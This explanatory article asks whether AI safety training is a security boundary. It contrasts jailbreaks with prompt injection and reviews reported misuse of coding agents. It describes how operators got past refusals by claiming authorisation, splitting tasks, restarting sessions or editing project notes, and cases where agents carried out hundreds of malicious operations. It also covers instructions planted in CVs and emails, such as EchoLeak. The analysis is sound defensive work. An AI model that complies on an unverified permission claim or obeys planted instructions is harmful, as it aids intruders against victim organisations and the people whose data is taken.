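# Jailbreaks and enterprise security: is safety alignment a security boundary?

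## What are jailbreaks, safety training and security boundaries?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safety training or other safeguards exist to prevent. Companies that sell chatbots and AI assistants train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with malware, but people keep finding ways round the refusals. Organisations that use these models, or that attackers might target with them, need to know how far they can rely on those refusals. Security engineers use the term "security boundary" for a separation strong enough to rely on when designing a system. People disagree about whether safety alignment, the result of safety training, is a security boundary, partly because they use the same words for different things.

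### The parts of an AI system

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text. Its input is one long sequence of tokens that includes the operator's instructions, the user's messages, and any web page or document the product fetches. The operator is the company running the product, often a different firm from the developer that trained the model. The operator's standing instructions form the system prompt, which comes before the user's messages. A bank might use its system prompt to limit the model to questions about accounts and cards.

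Safety training comes after the main training run and teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well on a learned measure of human preference. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, but adds no separate checking step. The model predicts the text of a refusal by the same process it would otherwise use to answer the request.

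A safety classifier is a second model that separately checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers often use one with a model that has already had safety training, so that a jailbreak has to get past both.

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by reading files, sending email or running code. While a chatbot that breaks its rules produces bad text, an agent that does so can take any action its tools and permissions allow.

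### Jailbreaks

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains widely used catalogues of attack techniques. Its catalogue for AI systems, *ATLAS* (2026), lists the jailbreak as technique AML.T0054, in which an adversary induces an LLM to "ignore, circumvent, or override" its safety behaviour or guardrails and so obtains output that the model should withhold. According to the entry, attackers mainly aim either to extract information or harmful content, such as malicious commands, or to achieve privilege escalation, which here means getting the model to use its tools for the attacker's purposes. MITRE grades the technique's maturity as "Realized", above "Demonstrated" and "Feasible".

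Most jailbreaks are written in ordinary prose. MITRE's list of common strategies includes role-play, fictional framing, translating or encoding the request, and long conversations that start harmlessly and escalate in small steps. Attackers can also use programs to generate variations on these strategies, or to optimise a string of tokens directly, which produces text that looks like nonsense to a person. MITRE also counts changes to a model's weights as jailbreaks, which is broader than the definition above. This matters for models whose weights are publicly available, because anyone who downloads them can train away the refusals without having to write a jailbreak prompt.

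A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour rather than one answer. Researchers usually report an attack's success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which it gets the forbidden behaviour. These two rates can differ greatly when attackers can retry. If an attack works on 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, it will succeed at least once in fifty tries about 64% of the time.

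People sometimes disagree about whether a bypass is a jailbreak. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over what Anthropic called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The security expert Katie Moussouris called it "the model working as intended". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collects both statements in *16 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*.

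### How prompt injection differs

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content a model reads, such as an email or web page, so that the model follows them against its user's or operator's wishes. Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which a program pastes untrusted text into a database command and the database runs it. In *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, Willison (2025) uses the term only for attacks on applications that join trusted instructions to untrusted text, and uses "jailbreak" for attacks on the safety filters of the model itself.

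In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model's rules, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user, who may only have asked for a summary of the morning's email.

Willison's standard example of prompt injection is an assistant that can search and send a person's email. A stranger emails it, asking it to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The message doesn't resemble the requests that safety training teaches a model to refuse, and it might be routine if it came from the account's owner. It is harmful because of who sent it. A filter trained on known jailbreaks may let it through, so Willison warns buyers against products that rely on such filters to protect against injection. Security engineers have long called this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a privileged component tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks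 them.

Willison also thought prompt injection was much more serious than jailbreaking. In March 2024, he wrote that the usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. That ranking suits a chatbot with no tools. But he also reasoned that the damage from an injection depends on what the application can do, and the same is true of a jailbreak once the model has tools that its user doesn't. MITRE now lists this arrangement as something adversaries can abuse.

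Jailbreaks and prompt injections can overlap. Operators often write their restrictions into the system prompt, and a user who gets the model to ignore them has overridden trusted text with untrusted text, so the attack is both a jailbreak and an injection. An injected document can also contain a jailbreak, to get past refusals that would otherwise stop the planted instruction. Catalogues of attacks also classify them differently. MITRE has a category of "direct" prompt injection in which the user is the attacker and may want only harmful content. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Either scheme works for sorting incidents, but merging the terms hides who the victim is, which an organisation needs to know when choosing defences.

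### What Microsoft means by a security boundary

Microsoft is unusually explicit about security boundaries in its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*. The company publishes the document to tell outside researchers which reported flaws it intends to fix with a security update. Announcing the first version in September 2018, Nate Warfield of the Microsoft Security Response Center said the company wanted to be more open about how it makes that decision. The latest revision dates from October 2024.

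The document defines a security boundary as a "logical separation between the code and data of security domains" that have different levels of trust. In *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* (2007), Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich described it as a wall that code and data can pass only when a security policy authorises it. Microsoft lists ten security boundaries for Windows. The kernel boundary separates the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware, from ordinary programs. A program without administrator rights must not be able to reach or tamper with the kernel's code and data. The user boundary is meant to stop one user from doing the same to another user's code and data on the same machine.

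If a reported flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or a security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise, by default, it considers the flaw for the next version of Windows, though it may make exceptions.

Microsoft also lists some components that people commonly mistake for security boundaries, and says that nothing in Windows is a boundary unless the company has named it as one. The list includes Windows Server Containers, which run applications side by side on a shared kernel. Microsoft tells customers who host mutually hostile tenants to use a stronger kind of container. The list also includes the separation between an administrator and the kernel. An administrator can already turn off security features and uninstall updates, so a boundary there would protect very little.

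Microsoft makes different promises about the security features that build on the boundaries. It expects some, such as BitLocker disk encryption, to provide protection without built-in exceptions, and it intends to fix failures in them as it would for a boundary. It classes sixteen others as defence-in-depth features, which make attacks harder but have known limits. These include User Account Control (UAC), which asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, and address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which puts a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker who has found a memory bug does not know which addresses to target.

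By default Microsoft does not patch a bypass of either, because it considers that the bypass alone poses no direct risk. The attacker still needs a flaw in a real boundary or another trick, such as deceiving a person. Many defence-in-depth features are nonetheless covered by Microsoft's bug bounty programmes, so the company will pay for reports of bypasses it has not promised to fix. Under the criteria, a feature that depends on a protection Microsoft does not promise to defend gets no such promise itself. For example, Shielded Virtual Machines protect a virtual machine from the administrator of the computer it runs on, but Microsoft does not promise to fix bypasses of them because they depend on that administrator being unable to compromise the kernel, which it does not promise to prevent.

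### Useful controls that are not boundaries

Whether a feature is labelled a security boundary can determine whether a way around it counts as a security bug, as the history of UAC shows. UAC runs an administrator's programs with ordinary rights until the administrator approves more. But the ordinary and elevated programs belong to the same account, so hostile code has several ways to get from one to the other. Russinovich wrote that these routes, "regardless of ease or scope", were not security bugs. Microsoft shipped UAC anyway because it wanted people to run Windows with ordinary rights and software makers to write programs that work with those rights.

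Malware regularly uses known techniques for getting round UAC. In January 2026 Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, pointed to a public tool that lists 81 of them. Microsoft has closed some, but others still work on current Windows 11. The researcher who wrote the post had noticed a potential bypass years earlier and saw no point in reporting it, because UAC was not a security boundary.

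Microsoft's intended replacement, Administrator protection, runs elevated programs in a separate hidden account and grants administrator rights only when a task requires them. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give each user or program only the access its task needs. In a May 2025 post, Microsoft called the feature a "new security boundary". Project Zero's researcher found nine ways to bypass it, including one that used the behaviour he had kept to himself, and this time Microsoft fixed all nine. Microsoft later wrote in the release notes for a Windows update, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), that Administrator protection "is not classified as a formal security boundary" but still hardens Windows against attempts to gain higher privileges. The feature still uses a separate account, but without the boundary label, users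 have lost their clearest reason to expect Microsoft to patch a bypass.

Adam Shostack, who teaches threat modelling (working out in advance how a system might be attacked), dislikes tying the word to a promise. In *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he says he would normally use "trust boundary" where Microsoft uses "security boundary". He quotes Crispin Cowan's explanation that Microsoft's term has in practice come to mean a trust boundary the company has defended well for years. Shostack would rather companies commit to every trust boundary they define and publicly abandon those they cannot defend. He adds that Microsoft did abandon UAC as a boundary after an internal team showed that nobody could defend it, but that UAC was still worth having.

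His complaint is a good reason to keep the terms apart. A system's design determines where levels of trust change, and any product that feeds strangers' emails to a model has such a place, even if nothing guards it. A security boundary also requires an enforced separation at that place and an owner who treats a crossing as a defect to fix. "Security control" is a much broader term for any measure that reduces a security risk, even if someone can bypass it. It covers all security boundaries as well as many good measures that are not boundaries.

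The dispute over safety alignment is about the difference between a useful control and a security boundary. Evidence that refusals stop most people who ask for malware would show that safety training is useful, but would leave open whether an organisation can let anything depend on refusals alone. A successful jailbreak does not make safety training worthless, just as a bypass does not make ASLR worthless. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Microsoft can leave ASLR bypasses unpatched only when real boundaries stand behind it. A model's refusal may be backed by a classifier or by strict limits on what an agent's tools can reach, or it may be the only protection.

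Jailbreaks can affect an organisation in two ways. An attacker can jailbreak a model unconnected to the organisation and use it to prepare or carry out an attack on the organisation. Someone can also get around the restrictions on the organisation's own AI systems, either as a user typing into them or as an outsider planting hostile text in content they process.

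## How do attackers use jailbroken models against an organisation?

Attackers can use a jailbroken model against an organisation that doesn't use AI itself. The attacker opens an account with an AI provider, steals someone else's, or downloads a model and runs it privately, then gets the model to help with phishing, malware, reconnaissance or the break-in itself. The organisation sees only the phishing email, the scan of its servers or the login with a stolen password, and usually cannot tell whether a model helped or which one it was.

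AI providers see more, because the requests pass through their systems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% of the accounts used Anthropic's Claude models to develop malware, and 65% used them to disguise code or files to evade security software. Only 6.5% used them for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others on the network). Over the year, attackers shifted slightly from preparation towards work inside victims' networks. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so its percentages may not hold for all misuse of Claude, let alone misuse of other models.

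Attackers can now run phishing with little human effort. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that automated most of its phishing. AI workflows registered domain names, set up servers, sent the emails and watched for successful compromises. Other agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it.

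Attackers need no jailbreak for some of this work, because the requests look harmless. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes Bissa Scanner, a mass-hacking platform with more than 900 confirmed compromises. Its operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to understand and repair the platform's code, and investigators documented no jailbreak. Counts of AI misuse include cases like this, so they overstate how much attackers depend on jailbreaks.

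### An espionage campaign, stage by stage

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of where a refusal might interrupt an attack. In September 2025 the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based partly on request rates too high for a human to sustain.

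The attackers chose the targets themselves, then persuaded Claude to take part by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences. If Claude had refused, they would have lost their automated labour before the attack began, but they would still have had their list of targets and their tools, which were mostly open-source programs that professional testers also use.

Claude then mapped the targets' networks and looked for weak points. It was unlikely to refuse because the attackers' software divided the operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own.

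The next step was to find a flaw, write an exploit for it and break in. In Anthropic's example, this took Claude one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit. This was the last stage at which Claude could have kept the attackers out by refusing.

Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates and tested which systems they gave access to. If it had refused, the operators would have had to do this by hand, which is slower and gives the victim longer to notice. Claude also searched databases and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The cover story doesn't explain this well, since a tester hired to show that a database is exposed has little reason to rank its contents that way. But by then a refusal could only have limited the loss. Finally, Claude documented the operation in notes that other teams could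 work from, a task much like writing a consultant's report.

Claude also mistakenly reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

Outsiders have been able to do little to check Anthropic's account because the company published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could look for. Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed the report for this reason. Several later cases have better evidence because researchers recovered the attackers' records.

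### What attackers asked, and when models refused

Coding agents store a log of prompts on the computer where they run. *Keep going bro you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, analyses logs from agents including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Nick Biasini of Talos said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the agents' operators had exposed the files by mistake.

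Talos published neither the total number of logs nor an overall refusal rate. It did describe individual operators in detail:

| Operator | What the operator wanted | How the model responded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a network of hijacked devices | Tools to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network | Built the basic tools, then objected repeatedly | The operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
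| Bulk mailer (5 sessions) | A system to email tens of millions of people | Called the plan close to phishing, then dropped the objection when told that the recipients were former users | A working but fault-ridden platform |
| Spanish-speaking cryptocurrency thief | Flaws in apps that run inside Telegram | Refused | An uncensored model did the work, and the operator's agent copied a database of over 1,300 users |
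| Brazilian tester, possibly legitimate (64 sessions) | Attacks on shopping, health-care and other sites | Refused an exploit and a fake form for stealing passwords, but helped with other attacks after brief claims of ownership | About 1.9 million password guesses, none correct |
| Chinese-speaking operator (2 long sessions) | Free access to live camera feeds, supposedly for a hacking contest | Took more than 4,200 actions | Access to recordings, but a failed attempt to take over a server |
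| Users of the Hephaestus toolkit | Unattended break-ins | Hardly ever objected | Compromises, mainly in South-East Asia |

Most operators in the Talos logs simply said they had permission. They claimed to own the target, to be taking part in a hacking contest, or to be working for a bug bounty, a reward that companies pay for reports of flaws. Some saved the claim in the agent's long-term memory so it applied to every later session. Others split a job into innocent-looking pieces, as the Hephaestus developers did across more than a dozen agents. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks. A separate set of recovered logs, in CloudSEK's *AI agent driven offensive operation crypto wallet credential compromise*, contains a reusable false claim of authorised testing.

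When apparent novices requested attacks on particular companies, models often refused to continue without proof of authorisation, though repeating that the work was for a bug bounty was sometimes enough. Biasini had hoped for more protection, but told Axios that the models were "in a tough spot" because professional testers make the same requests. Testers differ from attackers in having the owner's consent, which the model cannot verify from inside the conversation.

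The logs are strong evidence that simply claiming permission can work, but weaker evidence of how often it does. Talos could study only operators who carelessly exposed their files, and anyone who gave up after the first refusal would have left little to study. Some operators may also have had the permission they claimed. Talos judged one to be a legitimate researcher working within the written rules of a real bug-bounty programme.

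Skilled operators got much more out of the models. Novices produced tools that worked poorly and couldn't repair them, while experts built systems that ran whole campaigns.

### The Aur0ra gang

The best-documented criminal case of 2026 involves Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that left one of its servers open to the internet. The security company Gambit found 28 chat sessions there between the gang and the coding agent Cursor, dating from 8 April to 21 May. Gambit said the agent was running Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was by then much less capable than Anthropic's best model. Reuters independently reviewed parts of the logs and, in a story carried by Claims Journal (2026), identified six victims, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German manufacturer of garage doors and a Louisiana title insurer.

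The gang told the agent that the attacks were part of a simulation. The agent then carried out hundreds of malicious operations, including stealing passwords and taking over important accounts. It refused a few times, but the gang almost always got past the refusal by starting a new conversation and insisting again that this was a test. In one log, the agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is a test environment, so it is legal."

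Gambit's Eyal Sela estimated from reading the logs that the agent made the gang 30 to 50% faster, but there was no similar attack without the agent to compare against. Reuters could not establish how far the agent had contributed to the break-ins. Most of the commands it ran failed at first and needed correcting, according to UltraViolet Cyber's *Threat advisory Aurora ransomware and AI assisted exploitation*, which draws on Gambit's research. The agent seems to have saved skilled people time on attacks they could have carried out without it.

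### How much does the jailbreak add?

Anthropic measures "uplift" as how much more harm an attacker does with AI than without it. This overstates the effect of a jailbreak, because an attacker who meets a refusal can try another company's model, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) or ordinary hacking tools. The jailbreak adds only what the jailbroken model can do beyond the best of these alternatives, which severity ratings for jailbreaks can score as "capability gain". None of the investigations above measured this difference.

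There is good evidence that attackers switch models when one refuses. The Spanish-speaking operator in the Talos study spent a long time arguing with a model that refused, then moved to an uncensored one and made quick progress. In the breach of nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, a single operator used 1,088 prompts to get Claude to run 5,317 commands, according to Check Point Research. Claude refused at first, but the operator got round this by changing the project notes that Claude Code reads at the start of each session. When Claude later stopped answering some requests, the attacker turned to ChatGPT for help with lateral movement, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*. One company's refusals do little to protect the victim if a rival's model is capable enough and complies.

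The Mexican case is also uncertain. SC Media noted that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. Gambit, which uncovered it, published its findings alongside news that it had raised $61 million, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). But the account of the attacker's methods is based on files recovered from the attacker's servers, which is more evidence than Anthropic offered for the espionage campaign.

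Open-weight models are already good enough for some crimes. EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals can rent, uses versions of Meta's Llama to read stolen email and draft fraudulent payment requests in the victim's style. Its developers still built in a jailbreak, a claim that the model is helping with an authorised test, so customers don't have to write one. Check Point Research concluded that the developers used open-weight models for the riskiest writing to avoid OpenAI's closer monitoring.

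Many attacks are also old ones done faster. Researchers at the firm OALABS studied more than 1,000 agent sessions from an intruder who had little skill, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The security vendor Mend explains in *When the guardrails held and the attack still worked* that the agents broke in through published vulnerabilities. An experienced attacker could have exploited these without AI, but this one probably could not have exploited so many, so AI helped him considerably. It is unknown whether an open-weight model would have helped him as much.

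Attackers' choices suggest that commercial models still have an advantage. Most of the models in Talos's logs were closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the provider, and criminals steal and trade access to such models. This evidence is limited, because even a small advantage would justify a jailbreak that takes one false sentence, and a stolen account also saves money and hides the user. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic, which reports that one criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. The group evidently expected a better model to be worth the effort.

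AI has given attackers much more speed and reach, but jailbreaking itself seems to have contributed only modestly in most of these cases, because the attackers generally used mid-range models for work that other models or skilled people could also do. Jailbreaking would contribute more if the model were well ahead of anything freely available. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards, so these cases are also poor evidence of how well the most heavily protected models resist jailbreaks.

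### What refusals still cost an attacker

Switching models takes time, and the new model may be worse. Evading refusals also takes effort. The Hephaestus developers had to break their operation into 15 narrow playbooks and choose neutral wording. A novice is less able to do this or to run an open-weight model well. In the OALABS case, the agents also kept refusing some requests that were plainly harmful whatever the cover story. However the intruder argued, they would not target a private individual and their family, or write a plan for making money from stolen passwords.

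Attackers who try to jailbreak a commercial model also leave records on a service that its provider monitors. The espionage group's cover story worked at first, but Anthropic eventually detected the group's sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse. Guru and colleagues likewise used their 832 cases to update Anthropic's detection systems. Attackers can avoid this monitoring by running a model privately, but they give up the convenience and strength of commercial models.

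Detection can fail badly. The intruder in the OALABS case ran more than 1,000 sessions, but the agents recorded only a handful of policy violations. Investigators learned his name because he had asked the same agent to improve his résumé.

Account bans are much less effective against attackers who use stolen access keys. Anthropic reports that affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and that a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activity appears to come from a genuine customer, and if the provider blocks one key, the attacker can switch to another stolen one.

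Refusals are therefore a security control in the broad sense, because they stop some attackers and slow others. But this benefit is spread across all potential victims, and no single organisation can rely on it.

### What the victim can do

An organisation cannot fix the attacker's model, and its own systems will rarely reveal that a model was involved. Check Point Research found that every operation in its review was discovered through the attackers' mistakes or a provider's monitoring rather than the victim's controls. In Axios, Biasini advised companies not to trust model guardrails.

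The most useful response is to fix known vulnerabilities sooner, because the intruder in the OALABS case relied on them and automation lets an attacker try them against far more targets. Mend recommends this and has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells software for the purpose, but the attack record supports the advice. Check Point Research cites a flaw in LMDeploy, a program for running AI models, that attackers exploited within 12 hours of its publication, so a monthly patching cycle is too slow for systems that face the internet.

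Companies need to respond equally fast to stolen credentials. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers used a single stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Changing the stolen password may not remove them, because these groups create new keys and forge login sessions once inside. Anthropic also advises companies to guard AI access keys as carefully as their live-system credentials, since attackers can use a stolen key to attack others at the owner's expense and make the attacks appear to come from the owner.

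Detection is harder because malware that agents rebuild after each detection can change faster than defenders update their signatures. Check Point Research also warns that commands run by AI look much like the work of a skilled person. Biasini recommends logging what AI agents do on the network and setting up decoy systems, called honeypots. These partly solve the problem because legitimate users have no reason to touch them, so any contact is suspicious, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

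Defenders should also check before an incident that their own AI tools will help them respond to it. In July 2026 the main cloud model used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, refused to analyse forensic data from a breach, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*. Attackers who falsely claim to have permission may get past such a refusal while the victim's staff are still waiting for an exemption. Anthropic runs a verification programme for defensive security work, and an organisation that expects to need an exemption should apply before an incident occurs.

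## How can a jailbreak bypass an organisation's own controls?

An organisation's own AI systems can give an attacker access to its files, accounts and tools, which an outside model cannot. Companies connect assistants to email, document stores and customer databases because assistants can do little useful work without them. They then restrict what the assistant may reveal or do, often through the system prompt. Anyone who gets around these restrictions with a jailbreak can use the assistant's access to the connected systems.

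Employees can try to bypass the organisation's controls by typing a jailbreak into its internal assistant. Outsiders can do the same if they have access to an assistant, either as customers using a support chatbot or as intruders with a stolen login. People without access can plant instructions in an email, a CV or a web page and wait for an assistant to read them.

An attacker who jailbreaks a model gains only what the model can already reach or do. The jailbreak changes the text the model produces, including the commands it writes for its tools, but it doesn't give the model new passwords or connections. For example, a jailbroken shop chatbot with no tools can embarrass the shop, but it can't look up a customer's address.

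An attacker gains from a jailbreak only the access that the model has and the attacker lacks. An intruder who has stolen a finance director's login can already open the director's files, so jailbreaking an assistant that can open only those files adds little.

### An assistant with 10,000 documents

Suppose a company gives its staff an HR assistant that answers questions using 10,000 documents. All staff may read 9,800 of them, such as policies and forms, but only the payroll team may open the other 200, which are salary files. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them.

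In version A, the search runs under the assistant's own account, which can read everything, and the system prompt tells the model not to disclose salaries outside payroll. When an ordinary employee asks what a colleague earns, the software fetches the salary file and passes it to the model. The model should refuse to answer, and only that refusal keeps the contents from the employee. A successful jailbreak leaks whatever the search has fetched, and the employee can repeat it to get the contents of all 200 files.

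When hundreds of employees can keep retrying a jailbreak, even an unreliable one is likely to work eventually. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. A system prompt instruction not to reveal the salary files still has some value because it stops people who merely ask, but it is a poor choice as the files' only protection.

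In version B, the search runs with the employee's own permissions. After the employee logs in, the application passes their identity to the search software, which searches only the documents they may open. When an ordinary employee asks about a colleague's pay, the software searches 9,800 documents, none of which are salary files. Even a jailbreak that works every time would not give the employee access to any more files.

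*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) recommends that if only a secret document could answer a question, a search by a user without clearance should return nothing relevant, so that the model replies that it doesn't know. The paper also tested a mode in which the model received only descriptions of documents, such as their length and topic. The model could still answer some questions in general terms, but it couldn't leak details it had never received.

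The same design works for customers. If a support assistant can look up any order, only its refusals prevent one customer from reading another's orders. The developer can instead make the lookup tool take the customer's identity from their login and ignore any name the model supplies, so that a customer who jailbreaks the assistant can still see only their own orders.

### Where version B can go wrong

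Developers can easily build a system that resembles version B but checks permissions too late. A common shortcut is to fetch the best-matching passages first and filter out the forbidden ones afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, cites Namboothiri's finding that this approach still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of base queries.

A developer also can't safely leave the permission check to another model. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to enforce access rules based on employees' roles. In tests on synthetic data, the system got about 15% of decisions wrong. A conventional access list gives the same result however an employee words the request.

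But version B also reproduces any mistakes in that list. If someone in payroll has accidentally shared a salary file with the whole company, the assistant may find it for anyone who asks, without a jailbreak.

Search permissions also don't protect information that the model has already learned. If the company trains the model on all 10,000 documents, the salaries may end up in its weights, and a jailbreak could extract them even when the search returns nothing. For this reason, *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues for enforcing permissions during training as well as search.

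Hostile content is a harder problem, because Version B stops employees from exceeding their own permissions but doesn't stop an outsider from exploiting those permissions. Suppose a job applicant hides instructions in a CV, and someone in payroll asks the assistant to summarise the week's applications. The search runs with the payroll employee's permissions, which cover the salary files. If the model follows the hidden instructions, it can fetch those files for an applicant who has no access of their own. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same weakness in access control generally: an attacker with few privileges can plant instructions in a low-classification document, and the model may act on them with someone else's privileges.

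The applicant also needs a way to get the data out, which may be easier for a colleague. In an example from *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bob sends Alice an email containing hidden instructions. Alice's assistant draws on documents that only Alice may read and produces a response with restricted information disguised inside it, which Bob then decodes. The paper proposes that everyone who will receive an answer must have permission to see whatever went into it.

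### When the assistant can change records

Now suppose the company gives the assistant a tool for editing staff records, including addresses, bank details and salaries. Companies in a hurry may well do this before setting proper permissions. *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that connects an internal agent to live databases and lets it act on company systems because competitors have launched similar tools.

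In version A, the tool runs under the assistant's account, which can edit every record, and the system prompt instructs the model to change only the address and bank details of the person asking. An employee who jailbreaks the model can raise their own salary or redirect a colleague's pay. In version B, the personnel system checks each change against the employee's own permissions and rejects both of those changes. The employee can make only the changes they could already make on an ordinary form.

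Planted instructions are more dangerous when the assistant can change records, because the attacker no longer needs a way to get data out. Employees are entitled to change their own bank details, so a hostile document could make the assistant replace an employee's details with the attacker's. The personnel system would treat this as a valid request from a valid user. The table shows the most that each attack could achieve.

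| Attack | Version A (assistant's own account) | Version B (user's permissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee jailbreaks the search | Reads 200 salary files | Reads no new files |
| Planted text, while an ordinary employee is searching | Steals any of 10,000 documents, given a way out | Steals any of 9,800 documents, given a way out |
| Planted text, while payroll is searching | Steals any of 10,000 documents, given a way out | The same |
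| Employee jailbreaks the editing tool | Changes any record | Makes no new changes |
| Planted text, while an ordinary employee is using the tool | Changes any record | Changes what that employee may edit |
| Planted text, while payroll is using the tool | Changes any record | Changes what payroll may edit |

Checking the assistant's final answer does not solve this. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran nine jailbreak attacks against two small open-weight models with various defences in place. They found that a defence could suppress the unsafe final answer while the agent's planning, memory or use of tools remained unsafe. An HR assistant might end with a refusal after it has already changed the bank details.

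### The "inherently confusable" deputy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has set out why planted instructions are so hard to stop. The argument comes from its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. (The agency withholds most of its staff's surnames.)

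Developers can prevent SQL injection, David C explains, with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. LLMs have no equivalent, because the model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can label some of the text as data, train the model to prioritise instructions, or scan for suspicious wording. In his view, these measures all try to impose a distinction that the technology does not inherently make. Current LLMs, he writes, "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt."

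David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy. In version A of the HR example, the employee isn't allowed to read the salary files, so they trick the assistant, which is allowed, into reading them on their behalf. Developers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but he argues that they can't fully fix an LLM, which he calls "inherently confusable", and can only make an attack less likely or less harmful. When a model can call tools, he advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit an LLM.

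This argument is about guarantees and doesn't show how often attacks will succeed. David C accepts that marking external text as data makes injection harder, and he says only that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever mitigate the problem properly. He is more dismissive of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

His reasoning also applies to some jailbreaks. The system prompt and an employee's message go into the same sequence of tokens, so nothing inside the model guarantees that the company's restriction will prevail over the employee's request. It applies less to the refusals that a model learns in safety training, since those come from the weights rather than from text in the prompt.

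Version B takes away the privileges that an employee could exploit by confusing the model, but the model remains just as easy to confuse. David C endorses a stricter rule, which emerged from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An HR assistant that opened an applicant's CV would then lose access to the salary files, even while working for payroll. This would close the gap that version B leaves, but The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents." For example, a payroll assistant that lost access to payroll whenever it read an outside email could do little with payroll queries sent that way.

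David C also warns that companies may face a wave of breaches like those caused by SQL injection as they build AI into most of their applications. SQL injection led to a decade of breaches because companies built databases into their websites before safe methods became standard.

### Disclosed flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, is a good test of version B because it already worked that way. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Copilot could read the emails and files its user could open, and only members of the organisation could use it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could still steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email containing hidden instructions. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a work question,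 it could retrieve the email along with internal material, follow the instructions and leak confidential information to the attacker. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak.

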